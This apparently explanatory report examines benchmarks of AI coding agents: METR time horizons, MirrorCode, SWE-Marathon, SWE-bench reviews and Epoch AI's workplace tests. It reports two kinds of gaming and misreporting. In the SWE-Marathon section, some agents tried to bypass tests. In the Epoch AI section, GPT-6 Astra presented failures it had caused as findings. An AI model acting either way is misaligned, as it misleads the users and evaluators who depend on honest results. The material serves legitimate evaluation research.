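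To check that the flexible curve was not just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the tasks into five groups, fitted the curve to four and predicted the results on the fifth. Their curve was more accurate than a straight-line model on all twelve measures they tried. Most of the improvement came from models with short horizons. For the strongest models, all the methods gave nearly the same curve. This is reassuring for medium-sized tasks, because they begin just where the flat stretch ends.

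The reanalysis does not dispute the exponential growth. The fit does not use release dates, and its estimates of model ability, once rescaled, match METR's published horizons almost perfectly. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that METR's chart may therefore track general ability on these tasks better than it tracks human time. They also warn that, for tasks longer than the current ones, difficulty could level off again or rise steeply with length, and a straight-line fit would not reveal this. If 100-hour tasks were hardly more difficult than 30-hour ones, for example, a model could triple its horizon with very little improvement.

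### Whether the 80% horizons kept pace

A user who delegates a job usually wants better than a 50% chance of success, so growth in the 80% horizon matters at least as much as growth in the 50% horizon. If both grow at the same rate, the ratio between them stays constant. The table compares this ratio across models, separately for the two versions of the suite.

| Model | Suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
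|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | original | 36 seconds | 10 seconds | 3.6 |
| GPT-4 | original | 5 minutes | 1 minute | 5 |
| o3 | original | 92 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | original | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| GPT-4 | enlarged | 4 minutes | 37 seconds | 6.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | enlarged | 4 minutes | 29 seconds | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | enlarged | 719 minutes | about 70 minutes | 10 |

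The ratio nearly triples from top to bottom, which suggests that reliable performance has fallen behind. Forecasters took an interest because *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, included a curve on which the 80% horizon reached four hours by the end of 2025. In August 2025, tdko called GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes strong evidence against the curve. One of the forecasters behind the curve replied that it was a simplified version of their model, and that GPT-5 did not strongly contradict the original. Opus 4.6, which came out shortly after the end of 2025, had an 80% horizon of little more than an hour.

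Part of the apparent widening comes from METR's enlargement of its task suite, which raised GPT-4's ratio of 50% horizon to 80% horizon from about 5 to 6.5, although the model had not changed. The penalty on steep curves also widened the gap. Before the correction, Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of 63 minutes and a ratio of nearly 14.

On the enlarged suite, the 50% horizon doubled about every 4.6 months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, and the 80% horizon doubled about every 5.1 months. METR describes the two trends as very similar.

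Chance may explain some of the rest. When METR published its results for Opus 4.5, some readers took them as a sign that the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons was widening. A commenter disagreed in *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed*. Less surprising values would still have fallen within METR's uncertainty ranges, at about the 15th to 20th percentile for the 50% horizon and the 60th percentile for the 80% horizon. Deviations of that size are common in noisy measurements, and these estimates are imprecise. For example, the confidence interval for GPT-5's 80% horizon runs from 8 to 65 minutes.

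The estimates also depend on the choice of curve. METR normally fits a separate slope for each model, but its predictions for tasks left out of the fit improved when it used the same slope for all models, which suggests that much of the variation in slope was noise. With a shared slope, the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 is about 1 hour 36 minutes and its ratio is 5.2, close to the ratios of o3 and GPT-5. This cannot prove that the horizons kept pace, however, because a shared slope forces every model to have the same ratio. A more flexible method that fits the success rate locally gives an 80% horizon of about 67 minutes, close to METR's standard result.

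Moss argued that METR's 80% horizons were off by about a factor of ten, but METR's own alternative analyses changed them by at most a factor of two. The data support roughly equal long-run growth in the 50% and 80% horizons, though the 80% horizon may lag by up to one doubling in the newest models. A lag of one doubling would mean waiting about four months longer for 80% reliability on one-hour jobs than the 50% trend suggests.

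### The November 2026 results

METR's November update covers models well beyond the range of the old suite. According to Faisal, recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and the slope b is between 0.6 and 0.8, as it was for earlier models, the curve predicts success on 90% to 95% of one-hour tasks and 72% to 78% of eight-hour tasks. These percentages are rough because most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates.

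A working week is also longer than most people following the trend expected at the start of the year. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. After the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra called that forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December. The November figure is between the two forecasts, though the change of suite makes the comparison inexact.

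Cotra also doubts that a single number can describe such long work. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide because each step depends on the one before, but people can split a month-long project into parts that they work on separately, using a design document to coordinate them. An agent that reliably finishes 80-hour tasks might therefore make progress on much larger projects by dividing them up. Cotra thinks this probably won't work fully, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough could take two months.

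Kinniment and colleagues found much weaker results on work that requires judgment. Models improved at designing tests of AI systems, though none of the tests was useful yet. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on that task, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. METR has too few tasks of this kind to calculate a doubling time.

Slow or unclear feedback is one likely reason for the gap. A coding agent can run a test and learn within seconds that its change failed, and developers can use the same test to reward a model in training. A researcher who chooses a new direction may wait months to learn whether it was a good one, and reinforcement learning is hard to apply to such decisions. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the weak results on open-ended tasks did not surprise him, and he welcomed METR's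 move to test them.

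## MirrorCode: rebuilding whole programs from their behaviour

MirrorCode is a set of tasks in which an agent has to write a working copy of an existing program without reading its source code. Epoch AI and METR developed it to find the largest software project that an agent can complete on its own. METR announced its part in the project in April 2026 (Rein, 2026, *MirrorCode*), and the full version followed in June. Epoch AI estimates that the hardest programs would take a person weeks to months. That is far longer than a medium-sized task, and METR's older time-horizon suite had too few tasks of that length.

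### What the agent receives

All 25 target programs run from the command line, where a user types a command and the program prints text in reply. They include Unix utilities, bioinformatics tools, programming-language interpreters, and cryptography and compression programs. The agent can run the original program with any input and read the output. It also gets the documentation and a set of example tests, but has no access to the source code, the internet or third-party libraries.

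If the original is a calendar utility, the agent might run it for February 2024 to see how it prints a leap year, then for month zero to see the error message. It has to work out the rules from many such trials and write a program that follows them. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* stresses that the agent can always check its questions against the original program, so it has enough information to finish. But the agent can't see the original's design, so it has to devise a structure for the whole program, whereas an agent with the source code could translate it piece by piece.

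The harness is a simple loop built on Inspect, the platform that METR also uses. The model can run commands, edit files and check its code against the visible tests any number of times. The harness compacts the conversation when it outgrows the context window, and the model ends the run by submitting its work.

Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests, which Epoch AI took from the original program's test suite, from real data and from cases that language models helped to write. On average, 34% of the tests are hidden from the agent so that it cannot pass them all by storing the expected answers in a table. The scoring system also runs the agent's code in a separate environment that does not contain the original program, so the code cannot pass by calling it. Epoch AI tested these defences by instructing agents to cheat, and none succeeded with the current harness.

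To solve a task, the agent's program must print exactly the same text as the original on every test, including the error messages.

### Rebuilding gotree

The best-documented case is gotree, a program that biologists use to edit and compare phylogenetic trees, which show how species or genes descend from common ancestors. It has more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of Go code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks.

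At 40 hours a week, that is 80 to 680 hours of human work. The agent was therefore 6 to 49 times faster than a person, and cost $0.40 to $3 per hour of human work. These ranges are wide because the human time is an estimate.

The best copies of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only an unusual case in a little-used command that edits date annotations. Epoch AI calls these copies near-perfect, but under its scoring rule they count as failures, the same as a run that produced no program.

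The strict rule is practical because nobody has to decide which errors matter. A wrong date might spoil one biologist's results but not another's. If another program reads gotree's output, a single wrong character may also make that program fail.

The drawback is that a program with thousands of tests can count as unsolved even when nearly all of it works. If each of gotree's 2,001 tests passed independently with 99.9% probability, all of them would pass only about 13.5% of the time. In practice, failures tend to come in groups, because one faulty function can make many tests fail, so the chance of a perfect score would be higher.

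Results also depend on the pass mark in ProgramBench, a similar test run by the model-evaluation company Vals AI. Agents rebuild 200 command-line programs, each from a compiled copy and a description of its behaviour. The top models all pass at least half of the hidden tests on most tasks, but differences between them appear when the pass mark is 95%. For many programs, at least one model reaches 95%, but only some programs have been rebuilt perfectly.

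### Scores by model and program size

Epoch AI sorts the target programs into small, medium and large, and publishes results under two sets of rules. The paper that introduced MirrorCode covers every program, while the leaderboard, which Epoch AI updates as new models come out, leaves out the small ones.

| | Paper | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | all 25 | 15, medium and large only |
| Languages the agent must write in | all six for small and medium programs | two, usually Go and Ada |
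| Token budget per run | 1 billion, except for large programs | 10 billion |
| Time limit per run | none | 7 days |

On the leaderboard, each model attempts 15 programs in both Go and Ada, three times each, for a total of 90 runs. Its score is the average rate of perfect solutions across the 15 programs. The leaderboard includes Ada because models are trained on much less Ada code than Go code.

Epoch AI warns against comparing the paper's scores with the leaderboard's. Small programs count only in the paper's scores, so a model that rebuilds all of them should score lower on the leaderboard, but the tenfold larger token budget for medium programs could raise its leaderboard score.

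Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate under the paper's rules, at 56%. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) cites this result as a sign of significant room for improvement. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* gives the scores of the second- and third-place models and Epoch AI's figure for the previous year.

| Model | Solve rate on all 25 programs |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% |
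| GPT-5.5 | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 32% |
| Leading models a year earlier | about 30% |

The best score nearly doubled in a year, and the share of failures fell from about 70% to 44%. The earlier models could rebuild only simple programs, such as a calendar utility. Progress varied by developer, and Google's model in 2026 was only slightly ahead of the previous year's leaders.

All the models in the comparison reliably rebuilt small programs such as uuid, but according to The Decoder none solved a large one. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes the paper's statement that Opus 4.7 successfully reimplemented pkl, a configuration language from Apple with 61,000 lines of code. Both accounts can be true if pkl is in the medium group, or if "successfully" includes near-perfect copies, as it does for gotree.

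Lines of code are only a loose guide to difficulty. One target, qsv_select, selects and reorders the columns of a table, yet Clark lists it at 87,000 lines, presumably because that number covers the command's whole toolkit.

Seventeen of the 25 programs (68%) had at least one perfect run. This is higher than the best model's 56% because one success by any model in any language counts. Four more programs, including gotree, had a run that passed over 99% of the tests. The other four never reached 99%. Agents did worst on ruff, which checks Python code for mistakes and reformats it. They also struggled with giac_subset, a mathematics package, and mailauth, which checks whether an email comes from its stated sender.

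When a model did not fully rebuild a program, it typically still passed 90% or more of the tests, The Decoder reports. An agent can see which visible tests it fails, so one that stops at 90% has either left known faults unrepaired or missed behaviour that only the hidden tests cover. Missed behaviour is worse for the user, because the agent has no failed test to report.

### What a very large budget buys

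Many programming benchmarks cap spending at $1 to $10 per task, even for work that would take a person weeks. A $10 cap would have stopped the gotree run at about 4% of its eventual cost. Low scores on such benchmarks may therefore be due as much to the budget as to the model's ability.

The most expensive run that Epoch AI describes cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days without human help. It was an attempt at one of the largest programs, and it presumably ended short of a perfect score, since no model solved any of them. The leaderboard's seven-day limit would have ended the run 12 days earlier.

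The gotree and 19-day runs show that agents can keep working on one program for days, but not how the chance of success rises with spending. Measuring that would require running the same model on the same program with several budgets. Newer models are not consistently cheaper. On the same tasks, GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5, while Opus 4.7 cost about a third as much as Opus 4.1.

### Whether the models remembered the programs

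The target programs are open source, so their code was probably in the models' training data. An agent that rebuilds gotree might be partly reproducing memorized code, in which case it would do worse on an unpublished program.

Epoch AI checked each program for signs that models had memorised it. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation may have contributed to the results but did not dominate them, and expects the same abilities to carry over to unseen code.

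The successes are stronger evidence than the failures. Well-known programs tend to be both larger and more common in training data, so an agent could remember parts of one and still fail because of its size. The choice of languages makes memorization a little less useful, since an agent that has to write in Ada cannot simply copy Go code from memory, but a remembered design would help in any language.

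Epoch AI also keeps three of the 25 programs private. This makes it harder for developers to train future models on the tasks, which matters more for the leaderboard than for the paper's results.

### Exact specifications and instant feedback

Ordinary programming jobs seldom come with a finished program to imitate. In the rate-limiting job, the agent had no existing limiter to check for how to handle the change from one minute to the next. In MirrorCode, it could have tried that case on the original program and copied the result. MirrorCode also gives the agent hundreds of tests to run after every change, while many real projects have few.

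A reader commenting on Epoch AI's newsletter went further, arguing that most of the targets are collections of standard functions with little architecture, so an agent can divide the work into small pieces that models already handle well. The reader considered a score of 56% unimpressive under such good conditions, particularly as the simplest programs account for much of it.

Epoch AI partly answers this in its account of the design, noting that the agent starts with no structure and has to devise one for thousands of lines of code. Epoch AI also considers the test fair because the precise specification makes every task possible, so any failure is the agent's own. That argument supports MirrorCode as a measure of how well agents build software to a known specification, but it doesn't show how well they do when they have to find out what the user wants.

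Epoch AI has since tested this more directly by giving six models real tasks from its own work, as Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, met the standard it expects of employees. These tasks differ from MirrorCode in more than the clarity of their instructions, so the result can't show how much of the difficulty comes from vague goals.

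MirrorCode is harsher than ordinary work in one respect, because it can reject a program over the wording of an error message, which an employer would rarely do. But an employer would also care whether other people could read and maintain the code, and MirrorCode does not score that.

### SWE-Marathon

Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested agents in *SWE-Marathon* on 20 tasks of similar length but with more varied goals. Five involve building a working equivalent of a complete product, such as Excel or Slack. Others include writing a C compiler in Rust and making part of a protein-structure model run faster. Experts would need an estimated 40 to 400 hours for each task, a range that overlaps with the estimate for gotree.

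In the Slack task, for example, the agent has to build a chat service that runs on several servers and also accepts connections through IRC, an older chat protocol. Automatic tests check the programming interface, the IRC connection and what happens after a crash. Then a second AI agent operates the product on screen, as a user would. The run's score is the lower of the two scores, so a broken user interface fails the run even if every automatic test passes.

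The researchers ran 13 combinations of model and harness five times on each task, for a total of 1,300 runs. No combination succeeded in more than 30% of its runs. The models included Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so agents that solved about half of MirrorCode did much worse on these tasks.

One likely reason is that each task had a time limit of 2 to 10 hours, which the agents were not told, while Opus 4.7 took 14 hours on gotree. The feedback was also less complete. Most tasks came with some visible tests, but the hidden tests were stricter, and a few tasks had no visible tests. The two benchmarks differ in too many ways to tell how much either factor mattered.

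### Why the SWE-Marathon runs failed

Desai and colleagues examined 526 failures that were the agent's fault, from a subset that left out the product clones and five other tasks. GPT-5.5 read the record of each run and assigned a main cause.

| Main cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The submitted code did not work | 41.6% |
| The agent ran out of time | 31.4% |
| Reward hacking | 15.4% |
| The agent stopped too early | 7.6% |
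| The agent checked its work poorly | 4.0% |

The last row understates the role of checking. In 524 of the 526 failures, GPT-5.5 also found some weakness in how the agent had tested its work, so better tests might have exposed the fault before the agent submitted. The share for reward hacking is too high, because any sign of cheating put a run in that row even if it had also failed for another reason.

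Across all 1,300 runs, 13.8% contained at least one step towards cheating, such as opening a file of solutions. In 10.2%, the submitted work contained a clear attempt to bypass the tests. The scoring system caught all 132 of these attempts, although the count would miss cheating that left no trace. GPT-5.5 submitted work that tried to bypass the tests in 26% of its runs, compared with 0.5% for Opus 4.7.

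The agents also repeated themselves, and one made the same tool call 877 times in a row. In Claude Code, the success rate fell from 41.9% in the runs with the least repetition to 3.2% in those with the most. In Terminus 2, an open-source harness that the researchers used to compare models under equal conditions, 32% of tool calls duplicated an earlier call in the same run, the highest share of any harness, compared with 4% in Claude Code. Terminus 2 also accounted for 63 of the 83 timeouts that the researchers checked for repetition. Repetition uses up time, but an agent that is already stuck is also more likely to repeat itself, so these figures don't show whether repetition caused the failures.

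Token counts were just as poor a sign of progress. The median run used 7.6 million tokens and the longest 877 million, but the models wrote only about 0.5% of all tokens. Nearly all the rest was history that the harness resent with each call. If the same proportion held in MirrorCode, a budget of 10 billion tokens would cover about 50 million tokens of new text.

Desai and colleagues ranked the runs within each task by token use to allow for differences in difficulty. The fifth of runs that used the fewest tokens succeeded 11.3% of the time, compared with 8.3% for the fifth that used the most. On one task, converting a robot-control program from one machine-learning library to another, successful runs used about a quarter as many tokens as failed ones. A run that is going well can stop early, while one that is going badly continues until it reaches the time limit.

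The same bias affects the results for compaction. None of the 71 scored runs in which Terminus 2 summarised the conversation succeeded, compared with 8.9% of those without a summary. Summaries may have dropped details that the agents needed, but runs long enough to need one were also more likely to be already going badly.

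## What changes when people review the code

METR's time horizon and MirrorCode both count a run as a success when a program confirms the result. In most software projects, a person also has to approve the code. A developer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and a maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, reviews it and either merges it or asks for revisions. The maintainer checks whether the change works, is readable to others, follows the project's conventions and includes tests and documentation. METR has found that about half of the agents' changes that pass automatic tests would fail such a review.

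### How SWE-bench Verified grades a repair

SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard test of coding agents, is a set of 500 repairs to real projects. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each task starts from an issue (a bug report or request) that a developer resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the repair.

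After the agent edits the code, the grading program runs two sets of tests that the agent never sees. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved. The other set passes on the old code and should still pass, which checks that the change didn't break anything else. If the rate-limiting job were a SWE-bench task, one test might send a customer's 101st request within a minute and check for an error code, while another might check that ordinary requests still go through. The agent gets credit only if every test in both sets passes.

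OpenAI released the set in August 2024 as a cleaner version of the original 2023 SWE-bench. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original problems, with three engineers on each, and removed those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests. Leading models solved 40% to 52% of the remaining tasks in early 2025, according to METR (2026). By August 2025 the best score was about 75%, and six months later it was 80.9%.

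### Why laboratories moved on

As progress slowed, OpenAI reviewed the tasks to find out whether they were part of the cause. At least six engineers examined each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. Some tests checked for details that the issue never mentioned. In one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function named get_annotation, so a correct repair that gives the function any other name fails. Other tests checked for work that was missing from the task description. For a task from SymPy, a mathematics library, the original developer had resolved three issues at once, but the agent received the description of only one.

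About 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set, are faulty. An agent that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 84%, so a model at 80.9% has almost no room left for legitimate improvement. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed.

Models can exceed that ceiling by reproducing memorized answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the issue did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning included the approximate version of the software that had introduced it. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce original fixes or details of the task descriptions. A gap of a point or two between leading models may therefore come from differences in their training data.

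OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks. SWE-Bench Pro became outdated even faster. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the leading pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Some of the broken tasks had tests that were too strict, and others had tests that let incomplete work pass.

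Newer comparisons use other tests. On Terminal Bench 4.0, a set of long command-line tasks, MindStudio lists scores of 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra, 55.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 37.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI combines several software-engineering benchmarks into an index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Fable 5.1 leads Astra on this index by 167 to 164. These measures still separate the leading models but rank them differently.

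### Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real issues

Better tests would still miss whatever a program can't check. In August 2025, METR measured how much this matters by grading the same agent's work with automated tests and by human review. It used 18 issues from two large open-source projects, 15 from stdlib-js and 3 from hypothesis. The projects' maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each, averaging 1.3 hours, so most of the issues were medium-sized tasks. One was to add a function that splits text by visible characters, so that an emoji stored as several codes counts as one character.

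Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on the issues in a simple harness. METR then ran the tests the maintainers had written for their own solutions, which the agent had not seen. The agent passed all of them in 38% of its runs (±19 percentage points). METR discarded runs in which the agent had found the human solution online. It then reviewed 15 of the submitted changes by hand, each for a different issue, and judged that none was ready to merge.

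| Fault | Among 11 changes that failed the tests | Among 4 changes that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 1 of 4 |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 4 of 4 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 3 of 4 |
| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 3 of 4 |
| Other poor code, such as verbose or brittle code | 64% | 2 of 4 |

Every change had at least three of these five faults, and three changes had all five. Apart from errors in the core function, the faults were nearly as common in changes that passed the tests as in those that failed.

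METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make one of these changes ready to merge. For changes that passed the tests, the average was 26 minutes and the minimum was 15. The maintainers spent an average of 78 minutes on the whole job, so a passing change saved about two thirds of the work, not counting the time needed to read it. The estimates are rough because METR's staff made them by comparing the agent's code with the human version, without asking the maintainers.

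The tasks do not seem to have been unusually hard. METR had put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% time horizon at about an hour, and a 38% pass rate on tasks averaging 1.3 hours is close to what that horizon predicts. The drop to zero came from the stricter standard. METR took the tasks from an earlier trial in which AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers down, and it thinks the drop may help explain that slowdown.

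Fifteen changes are too few to show that the true acceptance rate was zero. If maintainers would have accepted 18% of such changes, a sample of 15 would still contain no acceptable ones about one time in twenty. The four passing changes are even weaker evidence, because with a true acceptance rate of one half, all four would fail review one time in sixteen. Both projects also have stricter standards than a small company's internal tool might need, and METR made little effort to tune the harness.

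### Maintainers review changes that passed SWE-bench

METR's 2026 study used a larger sample than the 2025 study and had four project maintainers review the code. Two were from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 changes that five models had written for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks, without being told which changes were written by AI. These tasks are smaller than the issues in the 2025 study. The human solutions changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the earlier study.

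All but 31 of the changes had passed SWE-bench's tests. METR included those 31 to see how often the tests rejected good work. They covered 27 issues, and METR found a valid fix for only one. OpenAI's audit found unfair tests far more often, but OpenAI had chosen tasks that a strong model kept failing.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Reviewers disagree about style, and standards shift over time. METR therefore treats 68% as a full score, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate scores 50%.

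Averaged over the five models, about 56% of attempts passed the tests. METR's unadjusted figures imply that maintainers accepted about 21% of all attempts, so they rejected nearly two thirds of the passing changes. Dividing 21% by 0.68 gives an adjusted acceptance rate of 31%, a little over half of the 56% that passed. This adjusted rate is the basis for METR's summary that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing changes.

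The adjustment adds uncertainty that METR's published intervals don't include. The 68% is based on only 47 human changes, so it could be off by about 13 points in either direction. The adjusted share of passing changes that maintainers would accept could therefore be anywhere from just under half to about two thirds.

Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes passed every test but contained bugs or did not resolve the issue. Others resolved the issue but broke something elsewhere in the project. The mildest reason was poor code quality, which covered wordy code and code that ignored the project's standards. The mix of reasons shifted between model generations.

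| Model | Passed the tests, of 95 tasks | What the reviews showed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | Starting point |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | Many more accepted changes, but also more that passed the tests with a faulty core function |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | Hardly more accepted changes than 3.7 Sonnet; many outright failures became working code of poor quality |
| GPT-5 | 61 | Much weaker code quality than the Claude models |
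| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | Mainly better code quality than Opus 4 |

In two comparisons between models, the change in test score was a poor guide to what changed for users. Opus 4 passed the tests on nine more tasks than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers would have merged hardly any more of its work. From Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5, the test score barely changed, but the code improved.

Across all five models, the adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score, though METR calls this difference only suggestive. When METR included only models that led the field at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn's tasks, the acceptance rate rose faster than the test score.

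*Are LLMs not getting better?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and questions whether the acceptance rates fit a rising line at all. The study's five models are too few to settle this. With 95 tasks each, an acceptance rate near one third has a margin of error of almost ten points either way, and the newest model dates from September 2025.

The same post reports METR's finding that the 50% time horizon falls from 50 minutes to 8 when success means a maintainer's approval. This drop equals 2.6 doublings. If the horizon based on maintainer approval grows as fast as the ordinary one, it would take about 11 months to reach 50 minutes at one doubling every four months, or 18 months at one every seven.

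Some newer benchmarks grade quality directly. Snorkel AI (2026) reports a "basic" solve rate, which counts changes that behave correctly, and a separate "tasteful" rate, which also considers bloated code and the project's own practices. Claude Opus 5 had a basic pass@1 of 62.1%, 40% higher in relative terms than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, which implies about 44% for Opus 4.8. More than 20 open-source maintainers helped build the benchmark in Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, spending over 40 hours on each task and defining what they would merge in their own projects. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, found that even the most capable models struggled to meet that standard.

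### From a test score to usable work

Suppose an agent passes the tests on 70% of tasks, and maintainers would accept half of the passing changes. Out of 100 tasks:

- 35 end in a change that is ready to use (0.70 × 0.50 = 0.35).
- 35 end in a change that passes the tests but needs more work.
- 30 end in a change that fails the tests.

The 30 failures are the easier problem, because the tests reveal them and the user can repeat those runs until they pass. But if half of all passing changes are unacceptable, half of the changes obtained by rerunning will be too, and someone will have to read about two to find a usable one.

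A higher test score also helps less than it seems to. If the agent's pass rate rose from 70% to 90% and maintainers still accepted half of the passing changes, the share of tasks that produce usable work would rise from 35% to 45%. If the pass rate stayed at 70% but maintainers accepted 80% of the passing changes, that share would rise to 56%.

### Epoch AI's employee standard

The models in METR's review studies are more than a year old. Epoch AI has graded much newer ones by hand, although on a different kind of work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks from its own operations. Epoch AI says the tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and the design of research projects. Only the data tools are close to ordinary software development. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee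 would get, and had one attempt without human help.

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), graders judged AI models' work by the criteria that Epoch AI applies to its staff. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. But Epoch AI would have rejected every result or sent it back for revision, and the criteria that the models missed may have been the harder ones.

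In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a finding about the models' abilities. Its code ran without crashing, so it would have passed a test that checked only for output. Models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. Epoch AI dropped one simple chart-making task from the set because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and has since automated part of that work.

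In the November round, Hong tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models, and again none met the employee standard. Neither round can replace an up-to-date version of METR's maintainer study because of their mix of tasks.

### Review comments and human first drafts

METR raises the main objection to reading its results as a limit on what agents can do. The agents had one attempt and received no comments, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. The 68% acceptance rate for human work strengthens this objection, because those 47 changes were finished versions that had already passed a review. Human first drafts would probably have been accepted less often.

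METR also made allowances for the agents by removing their leftover debugging files, telling the maintainers that the changes had passed automatic tests, and asking them not to reject a change for lacking tests of its own. In the 2025 study, all 15 changes had either too few tests or some other fault that would have kept them from being merged. Neither comparison between agents and people is therefore fair, and METR warns against using its results to make such comparisons.

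A round of review comments would help with some faults more than others. An agent can probably act on a note that a function duplicates an existing one or that documentation is missing, and clearer instructions at the start might prevent both faults. A wrong core function is harder to correct through review because the reviewer has to find the error before commenting on it. In the example of 100 tasks, if the agent fixed half of the 35 passing but unacceptable changes after comments, usable work would rise from 35% to about 52%.

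The objection matters more to someone who works alongside an agent than to someone who wants to hand over a job and use the result unread, because each comment is an intervention that takes a person's time. OpenAI's researchers have also complained about poor code from their own agents, and such code causes more problems if an agent must later build on it.

Public projects accept more of agents' work, which developers can revise before and after submitting it. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects merged 73.5% of the agent-written changes it studied, all meant to restructure code. Many of the merged changes still introduced new warnings from an automatic code checker.

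Merged code does not always work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged changes in which agents had tried to make programs faster. Nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower, and nearly half altered the program's behaviour on inputs that the tests did not cover. In a matched sample of such performance changes, someone other than the author had reviewed or commented on only 52% of the agents' changes and 59% of the human ones.

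Even so, projects do not generally seem to reverse agents' merged changes more often than people's. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged changes for 90 days. Projects reversed changes by OpenAI's Codex about half as often as human changes, and those by Cognition's Devin about 1.3 times as often. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code were statistically indistinguishable from the human rate. However, these figures cover only changes that someone chose to merge, and projects are more likely to reverse a change that breaks something than one that is hard to read.

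## OpenAI's record of tasks delegated to its own agents

OpenAI has studied the tasks that its own researchers give to coding agents during ordinary work, whereas METR and Epoch AI choose the tasks for their tests in advance. It published the results in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46% without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. Nobody had written tests for the delegated tasks, so OpenAI had to work out afterwards which ones had succeeded.

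### How OpenAI judged the sessions

A researcher might ask an agent why an experiment crashed, read the explanation and move on. No program checks whether the explanation was right. OpenAI therefore used another AI agent, which it calls an agentic classifier, to examine the sessions. The classifier labeled how long a person would have needed, whether the researcher's agent succeeded and whether the researcher had to intervene.

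The human times are estimates, because nobody at OpenAI redoes the tasks to time them. If the classifier is about as accurate as METR's experts, whose estimates were usually within a factor of four, a task in its two-to-four-hour band could take a person anywhere from half an hour to sixteen hours. The four to eight hours given for the longer tasks in the September report are also estimates of a person's working time, although Fortune (2026) wrote that the tasks "took agents" that long.

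Failed tasks may also be classified as longer than they were. An agent that struggles leaves a long record full of errors, which a classifier could mistake for a sign of a big task. Too many failures would then be counted in the longer bands, making agents look less reliable on long tasks than they are.

OpenAI measured success only on tasks for which it could find a "ground truth outcome", meaning evidence of how the work turned out. The September charts leave out every session whose outcome was uncertain. If 30 of 100 tasks had no clear outcome and agents succeeded on 32 of the other 70 (46%), the true success rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. It is hard to guess which end of that range is closer to the truth, because a researcher may close the window either after giving up on an agent or after getting a good answer.

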